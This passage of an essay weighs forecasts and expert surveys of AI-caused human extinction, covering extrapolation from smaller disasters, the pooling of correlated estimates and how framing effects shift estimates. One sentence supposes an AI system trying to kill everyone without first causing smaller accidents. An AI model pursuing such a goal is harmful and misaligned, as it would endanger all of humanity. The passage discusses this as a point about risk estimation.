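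### Forecasts of smaller disasters

None of the people in these studies has a track record on human extinction. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), the project involving Philip Tetlock that Harford describes, tries to get around this by including smaller disasters that people can check. Its outcomes range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the deaths of 10% of the world's population.

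The AIRO forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

Accurate forecasts of smaller disasters would be real evidence of a forecaster's skill, and podcast guests have no comparable record. They still wouldn't show that the same forecaster is right about extinction, because a correct estimate for a smaller disaster is compatible with very different chances of extinction. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of killing at least a thousand people by some date. Going from a thousand deaths to the whole of humanity takes about seven tenfold steps. If each step up is half as likely as the one before, the chance of extinction is 0.5 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.4%. If each step is a tenth as likely, it is 0.000005%.

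Such extrapolations can diverge widely. Beard and colleagues describe two sets of researchers who used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic starting from laboratory work on influenza, and whose answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. With AI, extrapolating from smaller accidents could also miss the danger, because a system that was trying to kill everyone might not cause a series of smaller disasters first.

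Pooling the answers of several AI forecasters also risks the double counting that Kauk warned about.

### When pooling beats a single guess

The case for averaging depends on errors cancelling out. Suppose the true probability of an event is 20%, and two people guess 10% and 40%. Their guesses are off by 10 and 20 points, or 15 on average. The mean of their guesses is 25%, which is off by only 5 points.

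If both guesses are too high, their errors don't cancel. If the true figure is 20% and the guesses are 40% and 60%, the mean is 50%, which is off by 30 points, the same as the average of the two errors, 20 and 40. The mean's error is never larger than the average error of the individual guesses, which is a good reason to prefer it to the guess of one person picked at random. The best guess may be closer than the mean, but that only helps if you know which guess is best.

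Size matters less than independence. If any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, then *n* equally reliable people are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. A hundred people with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about two. AI researchers read many of the same papers and hear the same famous names, so their errors are probably correlated, though nobody can measure by how much until the event has happened or become impossible.

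AI Impacts defends its surveys without claiming that the numbers are reliable forecasts. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys show this is wrong. Governments also have to act on some view of the future, and AI Impacts thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is deciding.

Shendruk disagrees that combining the experts' figures makes them more trustworthy. She writes that doing so turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". She also points to an admission in the 2023 survey's own paper that experts have been seen to forecast poorly.

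Her objection is correct if the individual figures contain no information about the event. Suppose a thousand people guess how many coins are in a sealed box that none of them has seen or lifted. Another thousand people might give nearly the same average, but it would reflect only how people guess. If each of them had lifted the box first, the average would be useful.

AI researchers know how current systems fail and how quickly those systems have improved, which bears on some of the steps towards a catastrophe but, as with Hubinger's forecast, not on all of them. Averaging their estimates should therefore help more with a question such as when AI will be able to do a certain task than with a question about extinction. A survey about extinction is good evidence of what researchers think, provided the sample is fair and they all answer the same question, but it is much weaker evidence of what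 will happen.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania argues that non-experts can usually trust a consensus, but that researchers in this field can't agree on anything. In the December 2024 survey, the median answer was 10%, but a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. The median is best read together with those two figures, because on its own it looks like a consensus.

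### If even the low figures are right

Sometimes the exact average doesn't matter. A reader responding to Hanania argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of human extinction call for much the same policy, because in both cases people should try to make the risk many times smaller.

Globaia makes a similar argument with the tournament's figures, which it can convert to yearly risks because they have a deadline. Spread evenly over 75 years, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,500. Globaia cites a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for an existing dam, whose failure would be a local disaster. The superforecasters' figure, the lowest of any group's, is about half that limit, and the AI experts' is four times the limit. Globaia doesn't convert the 10% from the later AI Impacts survey, because that question had no deadline.

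This argument works only if the low figures are roughly right, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. In an experiment from the same tournament, described by AI Impacts, people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than those from people who answered in the usual way. If the smaller numbers are closer to the truth, the comparison with a dam fails.

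AI Impacts replies that this effect has been found only once, and that respondents in its own survey who had thought hard about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest. The examples may also have lowered people's answers, as hearing a host say 50% might raise them. So the experiment shows that estimates can fall below 0.38%, but not that the true risk is tiny.

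A low average also doesn't show that regulation is unnecessary. Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to ban or restrict AI. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20% without regulation and 1% with it, and is 95% sure that regulation will come. Her estimate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or just under 2%. If a government decided not to regulate because of that 2%, her estimate would rise to 20%.
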